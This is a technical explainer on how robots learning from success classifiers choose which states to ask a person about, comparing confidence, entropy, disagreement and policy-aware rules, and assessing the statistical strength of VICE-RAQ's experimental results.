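For each pair of images, the program draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and uses it to blend them. If the first image shows a success, the second shows a failure, and λ is 0.7, the classifier learns to output 0.7 for the blend. A parameter α controls how strongly the images mix, and as α approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary training.

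Mixup also moves the scores away from the simple formula. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through a case with two inputs, one labelled positive a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. Ordinary training gives scores of exactly 0.25 and 0.75. With mixup, a flatter curve fits the blended examples better, so the two scores move closer together. The 0.25 and 0.50 in the bookshelf example are therefore only a guide to the direction of the change.

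A blend of two photographs shows two faint objects, not one object halfway between them, so the slope that mixup adds may not follow progress on the task. That may be one reason mixup slightly hurt pushing in simulation, although it helped with door opening and picking.

Li and colleagues use a different way of softening the scores. They fit the classifier once with the state in question labelled a success and once with it labelled a failure, and compare how well each label fits:

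score = p₁(success) / (p₁(success) + p₀(failure))

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities from the two fits. If the classifier treats each state separately, a state that the robot has visited n times and appears in no goal example scores 1 / (n + 2). A new state therefore scores 0.5, which encourages the robot to explore it, and the score falls to 0.01 after 98 visits. The score would fall in the same way for a real success that no goal example resembles, so a person would still need to confirm that success for this classifier.

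## Should the robot ask about its most confident states or its most ambiguous ones?

RAQ and VICE-RAQ both show the person the state with the highest score. Most work in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples that a person labels, instead recommends showing the person the examples the model is least sure about. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces that advice to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale and applies it to reinforcement learning by requesting feedback, after each attempt, only on the state-action pairs the learner is most uncertain about. Singh and colleagues report that a rule of this kind did not work well with their success classifier.

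### Five rules and three states

Let p be the classifier's probability of success for a state. The highest-score rule picks the state with the largest p. The simplest uncertainty rule picks the state with the largest entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at about 0.69 when p is 0.5. A related rule, margin sampling, picks the state with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely labels. With two labels, that gap is |2p − 1|, which is smallest when p is 0.5, so the two rules always rank a success classifier's states in the same order.

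A score near 0.5 can have two causes. The image may simply not show whether the task is done, or the labels collected so far may fit several different classifiers. An ensemble, meaning several networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights, can tell these apart. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, measure the disagreement among m networks as the average distance of each prediction pᵢ from the mean prediction p̄. Their distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and for one state the average works out to

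disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/m) × sum over i of H(pᵢ)

The disagreement is 0 if three networks all give the blocked view 0.5, and 0.25 if they give it 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69 in both cases, so the entropy rule cannot distinguish them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) selects questions by a similar difference of entropies, which measures how much information the user's answer is expected to provide about the true reward.

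Reddy and colleagues also use a novelty rule, which ignores the predictions altogether. For a single state s it amounts to

novelty = −(average over labelled states s′ of exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖))

where f is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. The value is −1 for a state identical to every labelled one and approaches 0 for a state unlike any of them. Their last rule picks the lowest predicted reward, which for a success classifier means the smallest p.

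Three states from the mug task show how much the rules differ: the odd pose (scored 0.97), the finished task (0.90) and the blocked view (0.50). For the disagreement row, suppose three networks give the odd pose 1.00, 0.99 and 0.92, the finished task 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the blocked view 0.50 each. For novelty, suppose the odd pose is at distance 3 from every labelled image and the blocked view at distance 2, while the finished task is at distance 0.5 from half of them and 3 from the rest.

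| Rule | Odd pose (false positive) | Mug on coaster (success) | Blocked view (unclear) | State it picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Odd pose |
| Highest entropy | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.69 | Blocked view |
| Highest disagreement | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | Odd pose |
| Highest novelty | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.14 | Odd pose |
| Lowest score | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Blocked view |

The entropy rule ranks the false positive last. It also selects the one image the person may be unable to judge, since the arm hides the coaster from them too. Over a full interval, the lowest-score rule would skip all three states and select an image with the mug nowhere near the coaster.

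Disagreement selects the odd pose here only because the networks agree about the blocked view. If they had given the blocked view 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it would have ranked well above the odd pose. Disagreement cannot exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, so a state with a mean of 0.97 can reach at most 0.13. If every network gives the odd pose 0.97, the disagreement is 0, which can easily happen when they have all been trained on the same 80 success images, with the same gaps. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that even studies comparing several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty have examined the resulting performance but have not systematically examined the estimates themselves.

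### The argument for the highest score

Singh and colleagues ask about the highest-scoring states mainly because only those states can be false positives and the policy is trained to reach them. In their view, the classifier does not need to be accurate everywhere, as long as it gives the policy no false positives. They also note that failures are plentiful in most tasks, so asking about an ambiguous state will usually yield another failure and little information about what success looks like.

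In terms of information theory, the ambiguous state seems the better one to ask about. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. An answer should supply that full bit for the state scored 0.50, but only 0.19 bits for the state scored 0.97, because the person will almost certainly say yes to the latter.

That calculation assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct, but classifier exploitation makes them wrong. A classifier can be right about 97% of all the images it scores 0.97 and still be wrong about nearly all of those the policy has learned to reach, because training has steered the policy toward the exceptions. If half of the top-scoring states are failures, a person's answer about one of them also provides a full bit of information.

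A small calculation shows where the balance tips. Under cross-entropy loss, a label y pushes the network's output (before its conversion to a probability) by an amount proportional to the gap between p and y. A state scored 0.50 produces a push of 0.50 whatever the person answers. For a state scored 0.97, let q be the chance that the person says no:

expected push = 0.97 × q + 0.03 × (1 − q) = 0.03 + 0.94q

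The confident state produces the larger expected push when q is above one half. If the classifier were right about itself, q would be 0.03 and the ambiguous state would be the far better question. But before the robot has completed the task for the first time, every state it has reached is a failure, so q is 1. As the robot learns and its best-scoring states turn into real successes, q falls and the advantage passes to the ambiguous state. (Active-learning researchers call this criterion expected model change.)

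The size of the push also doesn't depend on how often the policy chooses the state. In the simplified ten-step example, the policy chose the odd pose 68% of the time. If the person says no to the blocked view, that share stays at 68%, because the policy hardly ever chose the blocked view. If the person says yes and the blocked view's score rises to 0.90, the policy still chooses the odd pose 51% of the time. If the person instead says no to the odd pose, the policy almost never chooses it.

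The experimental support is thin, however. Singh and colleagues report no learning curve or success rate for the entropy rule, so readers cannot tell how badly it did, on which tasks, or whether they combined it with VICE. They remain open to using uncertainty, and suggest that measuring it better, for example with a Bayesian neural network (which learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single value for each), might reduce the number of questions below the fifty or so that a training run needed.

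### A different balance in VICE-RAQ

The two main reasons for asking about the states the classifier rates highest both concern false positives. But VICE-RAQ learns only from "yes" answers, which help most when the classifier has been scoring that kind of success too low.

In the bookshelf example, the left slot scored 0.25 and the right slot 0.90, which gives entropies of 0.56 and 0.33. If both slots appear in every interval, the highest-score rule always asks about the right one and the entropy rule about the left. Suppose that the user starts with 80 goal examples, 8 of them showing the left slot, and answers yes to 75 questions while the mix of states in the replay buffer stays the same. By the simple formula, the scores become:

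| Rule | Left-slot share of goal examples | Score of left slot | Score of right slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any questions | 10% | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| After 75 highest-score questions | 5% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| After 75 highest-entropy questions | 54% | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The highest-score rule makes the imbalance worse, and the entropy rule mostly removes it. Given enough questions, the entropy rule would stop favouring the left slot only when both slots scored 0.71.

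A real classifier would also give middling scores to near misses, particularly after mixup. Under the entropy rule, the person would then see many books stuck halfway into a slot and answer "no" each time, which would change nothing. The highest-score rule at least produces steady "yes" answers once the robot succeeds regularly. Which effect is larger depends on how many near misses the robot produces, and the missing comparison would have helped settle this.

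### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy and colleagues compared several rules in a system called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. RAQ can show the person only states that the robot has already reached, but ReQueST generates new behaviour for the person to label, so the agent can learn that a cliff is dangerous without driving off it.

The system first collects experience without any rewards, here mostly by acting at random, and trains a generative model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. It then searches for an imagined sequence of states and actions τ that maximises

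J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is one of four objectives: ensemble disagreement, highest predicted reward, lowest predicted reward, or novelty. The second term keeps the sequence realistic, where p(τ) is the sequence's probability under the generative model and λ sets the weight on realism. Each round produces one sequence for each objective. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model, an ensemble of four networks, learns from the labels. When the user is satisfied with the reward model, an agent uses it to plan its actions in the real environment.

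The reward-maximising questions, like RAQ's, show the user behaviour that the model rates as excellent, so that the user can reject any that isn't.

One test used a two-dimensional map with a goal region and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training, but in the upper right, near the trap, in the final test. Reddy and colleagues first supplied example behaviour that ran from the lower left to the goal, with neutral states on the way and good ones at the end. From this, the reward model learned to rate states further up and to the right more highly, even beyond the goal. The first reward-maximising questions were therefore about states in the far upper right corner. The simulated user labelled these neutral, and later reward-maximising questions were concentrated inside the goal. The disagreement questions moved to the edges of the goal and the trap, the reward-minimising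 ones to the inside of the trap, and the novelty ones to the corners of the map.

Reddy and colleagues measured the false-positive rate as the share of neutral and unsafe states that the model classified as good. ReQueST made these errors rare. Two baselines, in which the person labelled real behaviour in the training environment from either a reward-seeking or a random policy, produced models that stayed wrong about the upper right. ReQueST's model also identified all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap in the final test, while the baselines' agents failed 75% of the time.

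Most of this gap comes from the change of starting point. An agent that starts in the lower left rarely reaches the trap, so the baselines had almost no chance to ask about it. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. A robot that learns to push a mug on one table and then works at that table is in the second situation, so questions about its real behaviour should work at least as well as ReQueST's.

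### Which objectives mattered

To see what each objective contributed, Reddy and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Task | Objectives in use | What happened when one was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits | Disagreement, novelty | Removing disagreement hurt. Removing novelty hurt at first but helped later |
| Navigating the map | All four | Removing disagreement hurt. Removing any other one did not |
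| Car racing game | All four | Removing the lowest-reward questions hurt most |

This appears to contradict Singh and colleagues. In navigation, the system needed the questions about ambiguous states but did equally well without the questions about confident ones.

But the navigation test measured the reward model's accuracy on states drawn evenly from the whole map, and Singh and colleagues had said that accuracy everywhere was not their aim. A false positive in one corner barely affects this accuracy because it covers little of the map, even though a reward-seeking agent might head straight for it. Questions about states along the edges of the goal and the trap improve this accuracy directly. Removing the reward-maximising questions might have looked more serious if the test had counted false positives or trained an agent on each reduced model.

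The other two tasks provide even less evidence on the dispute. Digit classification involves no sequence of actions, so there was nothing to exploit, and Reddy and colleagues used only disagreement and novelty questions for it. In car racing, the test did measure how well an agent drove. The lowest-reward questions showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, and without those questions the model saw too few unsafe states to learn to recognise them. A mug-pushing robot has no shortage of failures to learn from, because nearly everything it does at first is a failure.

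Removing one objective also leaves three others that may compensate for it. No run used reward-maximising questions alone, as RAQ does, and the results come from only three random seeds per setting. The users were programs that always applied the true reward correctly, even to ambiguous images that a person might misjudge.

The setting of λ shows another drawback of inventing questions. In navigation, the system learned the task only when its questions didn't have to be realistic (λ = 0), because it had to ask about places the agent couldn't reach. In car racing, it did best under the strictest constraint, which required every imagined frame to follow from the generative model. Reddy and colleagues explain that users can find unrealistic frames difficult to interpret.

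### ReQueST with human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. Their agent had a first-person view of a simple three-dimensional world and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. In one version the agent could fall off the edge of the arena, and in another it had to avoid red blocks whose spacing determined the reward an ordinary agent would receive.

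Twenty contractors first explored the world for a total of 160 hours to supply data for the generative model. One contractor then spent eight hours watching 500 clips of imagined random behaviour and drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. These curves were used to train a first reward model. The system next produced 200 clips by adjusting the agent's actions to maximise the predicted reward in half of them and minimise it in the other half. It produced no clips aimed at disagreement or novelty. Drawing curves for the 200 clips took two more hours.

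In the version with the cliff, the finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learner with access to the true reward ate all three, but fell off at least 900 times while learning. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, including those the contractors had while exploring.

People can therefore answer questions about the extremes of predicted reward, even from blurry imagined video. The experiment does not show that extremes were the right choice, because no other agent received 200 more random clips instead. Rahtz and colleagues also trained on random fractions of the full set and found no noticeable improvement beyond around 250 curves, so the number of clips was probably not what limited the agent.

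They also tried a version closer to RAQ, with the labels good, unsafe and neutral in place of curves. An apple counted as good only at the moment of eating. This agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the first reward model learned very little about what success looked like. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the search for high-reward clips also suffered, because almost no small change to the agent's actions would alter the predicted reward. Their models were too poor to test this.

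The highest-score rule depends on a classifier that already roughly recognises success. Otherwise, the top-scoring states are close to arbitrary, and each "no" rules out only one of very many guesses. RAQ avoids this problem because the user supplies goal examples before training. If the user can provide only two or three photographs, however, RAQ's starting point may be closer to that of the sparse-label agent.

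Another failure in the same study arose because the questions and the reward didn't match. The curves rewarded the agent for being near an apple, so the best plan would have been to stand beside one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100, given whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and soon afterwards dropped below 0.1, as it should when an apple disappears. The agent found that it could collect the bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. The procedure that generated the questions had maximised the predicted reward without the bonus, so it did not favour clips of this behaviour. In RAQ the query and the reward use the same expression, which prevents this mismatch. A team that adds another term to the reward, such as a penalty for fast movement, would need to add it to the query rule too.

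### Questions that could change the policy

The user wants answers that improve the robot's policy, and high scores and high uncertainty are both proxies for that. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) try to measure directly how much an answer would help the policy. In their introductory example, a robot has time to collect only some of the food on a map and can ask how much a person likes each item. Two routes might be best, and both pass the cherry but neither reaches the pear. Ratings for those two items cannot affect the choice of route, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn.

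The method keeps several policies that might be optimal, given what it knows about the reward. It picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain:

π₁, π₂ = argmax of H(G(π) − G(π′))

It then asks the question q whose answer y should reveal most about that difference:

q = argmax of I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); y)

G is a policy's return and I is the expected information gain. The return is the sum over states of f(s) × r(s), where f(s) is how often the policy visits state s. If the rewards of different states are independent and the answers are exact, a question about s removes this much of the variance in the difference:

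(f₁(s) − f₂(s))² × σ²(s)

Here σ²(s) is the uncertainty about the reward in state s. A state scores high only if its reward is uncertain and the two policies visit it at different rates.

In the mug task, one candidate policy might spend ten steps in the odd pose, while the other spends ten steps with the mug on the coaster. The blocked view gets 0, however uncertain it is, because neither policy goes there. The odd pose and the finished task both get 100 × σ², so the robot asks about whichever has the less certain reward. This rule keeps what is right in both positions, since high scores attract the policy, but an answer the model can already predict would not change it.

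Lindner and colleagues tested the method with 20 questions on each of two simulated robots, which had to move down a corridor and stop at a goal. The figures measure regret, the return lost compared with the best policy.

| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best reward so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
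| Information about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Neither the uncertainty-based rule nor the reward-seeking rule did better than random questions. Both rules spread their questions along the entire corridor, while the policy-aware method started near the robot's starting position and moved along the corridor as the policy did. For the swimmer, the policy-aware method found a much better policy, though the reward it learned was not necessarily more accurate overall.

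A run of the method took about 40 hours of computation, compared with two or three for the simpler rules, because it retrained its candidate policies after each answer. Training them only once, at the start, cut the time to between 10 and 20 hours but raised the regret to 7.6 and 12. With neural-network reward models and 1,400 comparisons, the method did better than random questions on average across a set of standard simulated tasks, but worse on a few of them. Lindner and colleagues also assume that the agent can practise easily. A physical robot that learns to push a mug in 90 minutes does not have time to train a set of candidate policies between questions.

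An approximation that takes much less computation is to ask only about the policy's recent behaviour. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that questions chosen by ensemble disagreement often concerned behaviour that the current policy no longer produced, so the answers improved the reward model in states the agent would not visit. They instead drew pairs of clips at random from the ten most recent attempts.

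Hu and colleagues also drew half of each training batch from those recent attempts and applied each answer to several shorter extracts from the clips. With the same number of answers, the combination of all three changes beat PEBBLE and a successor, which both used disagreement questions, on six simulated walking and running tasks. It also did better on three manipulation tasks. The change in questions helped on its own when added to PEBBLE. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole replay buffer instead. A program gave all the answers, using the true reward.

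RAQ searches only the states reached since the last question, so some of its success may come from using recent states rather than from choosing the highest-scoring one. Hu and colleagues chose at random within their window and still did well. Testing RAQ with the highest-scoring recent state against a random recent state would separate the two effects. Random sampling is weaker with yes-or-no labels, however, because early in training nearly every recent image shows a plain failure that the classifier already scores low. A comparison between two poor attempts can still show which is better.

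In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) searched for the sets of states whose labels produced the best policy on a fixed budget. The best sets guided the agent along an optimal route and also helped it return after a wrong turn. Labelling the most visited states did not always work nearly as well. In some environments uniform sampling did surprisingly well, because rarely visited states were valuable. Their learner gives every unlabelled state a reward of zero or the minimum, so it never overrates one. The main lesson for a success classifier is that a rule for choosing which states to label can miss useful ones off the policy's usual path if it follows the policy too closely.

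### Two comparisons from 2026

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares three rules for choosing questions to learn a simulated person's preferences. Reaching 10% error took 958 answers with random questions, 563 with questions chosen for mutual information, and 413 with a rule named boundary lookahead. So asking about informative cases can more than halve the number of answers needed for an accurate model. But the advantage of mutual information disappeared as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random choice. Camera images have thousands of dimensions, although a network may compress them to far fewer.

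The clearest mathematical argument for asking where the policy is heading comes from work on language models. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a model that trains against an automatic judge, with a limited number of human labels to correct the judge first. They prove a bound on the loss from using the corrected judge r in place of the true reward h:

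loss ≤ (β/2) × coverage × variance of (h − r) on the labelled outputs

Here β measures how strongly training optimises for reward. Coverage is the worst-case ratio of how often the trained model might produce an output to how often the labelling scheme selects it. This ratio becomes very large if training can lead to outputs that the scheme was unlikely to select.

They analyze a case with one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates. The untrained model produces a bad output with probability ε, and each human label corrects only the output it covers. With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, their formulas imply that even 71,000 labels on ordinary outputs would probably leave enough errors for training to raise the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to at least 11%. Their scheme, envelope sampling, starts from the outputs that a model trained on the uncorrected judge would produce and gives extra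 weight to the rarer ones. It needs about 1,500 labels for a 95% chance of finding all the bad outputs.

The robot's recent states play a similar role, since its policy has been training against the current classifier. The result therefore supports Singh and colleagues on where to look for states to label, but not always taking the single highest score. Envelope sampling spreads its labels across everything that training might favour, because correcting one overrated output leaves the others uncorrected.

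RAQ could borrow this by drawing a recent state at random, with probability proportional to its score p. The person would then sometimes be asked about false positives like the one scored 0.85, which RAQ passed over because the finished task scored 0.90. If the robot visited both equally often and other states scored near 0, it would draw the false positive about 49% of the time. When thousands of plain failures each have a small score, some questions would go to them unnecessarily, so the robot would need to favor high scores more strongly, for instance by weighting states by p¹⁰ instead of p.

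### When each rule is apt

For RAQ, asking about the highest-scoring states is the right first choice. It suits the period before the robot first succeeds, when every top-scoring state is a false positive that the policy is moving towards. It depends on the user having supplied enough goal examples for high scores to be meaningful, and on the robot being used in the same conditions it trains in.

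By the earlier calculation, the robot should switch from confident states to ambiguous ones once the person accepts more than about half of the confident states it shows. If eight of the last ten answers were "yes", the robot has probably found the real task. Questions about ambiguous states can then settle where success begins, such as how far the mug may hang over the edge. Choosing these states by disagreement is preferable to choosing them by entropy, because disagreement skips images that are ambiguous to everyone. Measuring disagreement requires several classifiers, but the network that Singh and colleagues used is small enough to make this practical. The robot should still ask about a high-scoring state occasionally, because a new false positive can appear at any point in training.

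VICE-RAQ gives more reason to ask about states with middling scores once the robot starts succeeding regularly, especially when the task can be completed in several ways and the goal examples favour one of them. Asking about novel states is most useful early on, before the ensemble's disagreement is very informative, and the digit experiment suggests stopping this later. Asking about the lowest-scoring states suits tasks with a separate category of dangerous states that the robot would rarely reach by chance, but for an ordinary success classifier it only confirms obvious failures. The full policy-aware calculation could be worthwhile for a robot with a good simulator and an expensive expert, since the extra hours of computation would cost less than extra answers from the expert.

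The robot could also show several states at once. In a study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, simulated annotators looked at four items, picked the highest or lowest on some scale, and labeled it. Reaching 75% accuracy in classifying words as positive or negative took 468 of these questions instead of 1,310. At response times measured on real people, that is about 51 minutes of work instead of 95. On the mug task, showing the four highest-scoring states that look visibly different would let the person spot the odd pose and a successful push in the same glance.

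## How well did the original method work?

Singh and colleagues tested VICE-RAQ on six tasks, three in simulation and three on a real arm, and it did at least as well as every method they compared it with on all six. RAQ and VICE each solved some tasks and failed at others. In simulation, either could succeed in one training run and fail in another.

### Three simulated tasks

The simulations used a model of the Sawyer, a seven-joint arm from Rethink Robotics. The policy received only a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels, so it had to work out even the arm's own position from the image. In the pushing task, the arm had to push a mug from a random position onto a coaster. In door opening, it had to pull a cabinet door open to 45 degrees. The door started closed half the time and otherwise up to 15 degrees open. In picking, the arm had to lift a tennis ball from a random place on the table and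 hold it at a fixed spot 20 centimetres up, so the policy also had to control the gripper.

At the start, the user provided 10 goal examples per task. Singh and colleagues trained every method five times on each task, with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) each time. They also trained a policy on the simulator's record of success, which gave a correct reward of 0 or 1.

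| Method | Pushing | Door opening | Picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ | Solved in all five runs | Nearly 100% success in all five runs | Far ahead of the rest |
| VICE | Solved in all five runs | Some runs succeeded, others failed | Slightly better than RAQ |
| RAQ | Some runs succeeded, others failed | Some runs succeeded, others failed | Slightly worse than VICE |
| Naive classifier and correct 0-or-1 reward | Some runs succeeded, others failed | All runs but one failed | Most runs failed |

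(The paper is not quite consistent about RAQ in the pushing task. The text has it succeeding in only some runs, while the caption of the learning curves calls it comparable to VICE-RAQ. Both could be true if only one or two runs failed.)

Results varied a great deal between runs of RAQ and VICE, whereas the VICE-RAQ runs ended close together. This consistency matters as much as the average to someone training a real robot, who will usually train it only once.

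But five runs is a small sample. If two methods were equally good, a result of five successes against one would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and five against two about 17%. VICE-RAQ's lead over the naive classifier at door opening is therefore fairly secure. Its lead over RAQ and VICE on that task would be equally secure only if nearly all of their runs had failed.

### Three tasks on a real arm

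The experiments on a real robot used a Sawyer arm and 84 by 84 pixel colour images, again without joint angles or gripper position. The user supplied 80 goal examples per task. Singh and colleagues ran each trained policy for 10 trials.

| Task | Training | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Naive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 steps, about 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
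| Draping a cloth over a box | 25,000 steps, about 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 19,000 steps, about 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The standard for success was fairly strict. The mug had to sit completely within the coaster, and the cloth had to lie over the box without creases.

Singh and colleagues chose draping because a reward based on the arm's position cannot express the task. The robot starts with the cloth in its gripper above the box, and moving the gripper straight to its final position leaves the cloth off the box. They showed this by training a policy that received only the gripper's position and was penalised for the gripper's distance from the goal position. It learned the straight movement and did not drape the cloth over the box. Adding a camera would not have helped, because the reward would still have favoured the straight line. A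 hand-written reward for the cloth itself would have to measure its folds.

The bookshelf task was meant to show how a success classifier differs from a single target image. The shelf had several open slots, the arm started from random positions, and the goal examples showed the book in different slots. Singh and colleagues argue that a robot rewarded for similarity to one photograph would always carry the book to the slot in that photograph, even when another was closer. They didn't test such a robot, but the VICE-RAQ policy did use different slots from different starting points.

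### What the queries added

Adding queries to VICE, which gives VICE-RAQ, raised the success rate from 0% to 100% in pushing and from 60% to 100% on the bookshelf. In draping, VICE already succeeded every time, so the queries could not improve the success rate. The draping results distinguish the naive classifier from the other three methods but do not rank those three. Data on how quickly each one learned might have shown a difference between them.

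The cloth-draping task also shows that VICE can sometimes work with few goal examples. Eighty examples were enough there, although Singh's reason for adding queries is the need for thousands.

Adding failure examples from the replay buffer, as VICE-RAQ does, raised RAQ's success rate from 60% to 100% in pushing and from 0% to 100% on the bookshelf. RAQ asked about 75 of the 19,000 states in the bookshelf run, or 0.4%, and its classifier learned nothing from the rest. Singh and colleagues attribute VICE-RAQ's success to the combination of confirmed successes and failure examples from every visited state. RAQ may have done worst on this task because a book can come close to a slot in many ways, such as tilted, resting on the edge or pressed against its neighbour, and a person asked one question every 250 steps may not get to reject them all.

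VICE's failure at pushing on the real arm is harder to explain, because it had solved the simulated version in all five runs. It might have learned to push the mug with more time. The real run lasted only 6,200 steps, a quarter as many as draping had, while the learning curves for the simulated task cover up to 500,000 steps. Training may also have been unstable. *REBOOT* (2023), which used VICE with camera images to train a real robot hand, describes instability as a common problem with the method and reports that strong regularisation, including mixup, was essential. Singh and colleagues already used mixup, so if instability was the cause, mixup alone did not prevent it.

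### Ten trials and one training run

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of trials. For 10 successes in 10 trials, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the policy could never fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore recommends other methods for rates near 0 or 1, among them the exact interval of Clopper and Pearson. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of that interval is

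lower bound = 0.025^(1/n)

which is 0.69 for n = 10. A policy that succeeds 69% of the time would complete ten trials in a row about once in 40 attempts, so ten successes cannot rule it out.

| Observed result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

The intervals for 100% and 60% overlap widely. If two equally good policies had 16 successes between them in 20 trials, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 9% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the trials do not show that VICE-RAQ's policy was better than VICE's on the bookshelf or better than RAQ's at pushing. Five more trials per policy might have been enough to show a difference, since 15 of 15 against 9 of 15 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. A split of 10 to 0 would occur by chance about once in 90,000 times, so VICE-RAQ's pushing policy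 was almost certainly better than VICE's.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials. *Physical AI* estimates that it takes about 356 trials of each policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Matched trials, in which both policies face the same starting positions, are more efficient. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes an evaluator who did not know which policy was running and used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places. Such precautions would have been useful for the mug and the book, because random starting positions that happen to be easy can inflate a policy's success rate. For draping, Singh and colleagues mention no variation in the starting position, so the ten trials may have been nearly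 identical.

All these calculations concern how good one trained policy is, but a user needs to know how likely the method is to produce a good policy. For that purpose, the ten trials of a policy count as one observation, and Singh and colleagues appear to have trained each method once per task on the real arm. Suppose that VICE and VICE-RAQ each produced a working policy in half of their runs, much as VICE did in simulated door opening. On any one task, there would then be a 25% chance that VICE failed and VICE-RAQ succeeded, no matter how many trials were run with the two finished policies.

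Repeating the training would have been slow but feasible. Running all four methods five times would have taken about 30 hours of robot time for pushing, and about 170 hours for all three tasks. Robot researchers still rarely repeat training runs. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains real robots on rewards from a video-and-language model, also uses ten trials and a single training run for its real-robot experiments. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about individual tasks.

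The simulations repeat the training, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated training on the real robot. The real results show that VICE-RAQ can work on a physical arm within a few hours, and the simulated results suggest that its success there was not luck. The evidence that VICE-RAQ is better than VICE comes mainly from door opening, picking and real pushing. There is also good evidence that RAQ alone is unreliable, since it failed in some simulated runs and on the real bookshelf.

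### Comparisons the paper lacks

The experiments compare asking with not asking, but not asking about the highest-scoring state with asking about a random one, so we can't tell from them how much of the benefit comes from the choice of state. Suppose the mug is on the coaster in 10% of the states in the pushing run. Twenty-five random questions would then produce two or three confirmed successes, while the highest-score rule could produce up to 25. If VICE-RAQ still reached 100% with random questions, a few confirmations would be enough and the selection rule would hardly matter. If random questions lowered RAQ's success in pushing from 60% towards the naive classifier's 0%, that would directly support Singh and colleagues' case for asking about high scores.

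Printing the entropy rule's success rates separately for RAQ and VICE-RAQ would show whether the rule fails in both or only in RAQ, which depends more on its questions to expose false positives.

The most important missing comparison is with a version of VICE that gets as many extra goal examples before training as VICE-RAQ gets from its queries. On the bookshelf task, VICE had 80 success examples throughout training, whereas VICE-RAQ could end with as many as 155. *Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples for Learning without Rewards or Demonstrations* (2024) describes VICE-RAQ simply as soft actor-critic with a mechanism for generating extra success examples. If that is all the queries do, a user could take 75 more photographs beforehand and let the robot train without queries.

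If VICE-RAQ still outperformed VICE when VICE had 155 photographs, the advantage would have to come from which images the person confirmed. Those images come from the robot's own attempts, so they show the arm, the light and the slots as they appear during training. The pushing result is slight evidence for this. Its 25 questions could increase the number of goal examples by at most 31%, from 80 to 105, which seems too small to explain a rise from 0% to 100%. But each method had only one training run, so the difference could also be due to chance.

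The imbalance was greater in simulation. VICE had 10 goal examples throughout. In the picking task, where VICE-RAQ had its largest lead, it asked a question every 1,000 steps, and the learning curves extend to 800,000 steps. A full run at that rate would include 800 questions, so VICE-RAQ could have learned from many times more successes than VICE.

Anyone can run this last comparison with the code that Singh and colleagues released, because one setting selects the method and another sets the number of goal examples. For door opening, a question every 10,000 steps in a run of 300,000 steps makes 30 questions, so the comparison would train VICE with 40 goal examples instead of 10. Asking about randomly chosen states would require a small change to the code.

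### Results from other groups

There seems to be no published replication of the real-robot experiments. Two other groups have used VICE-RAQ as a baseline in simulation, and it failed in both cases.

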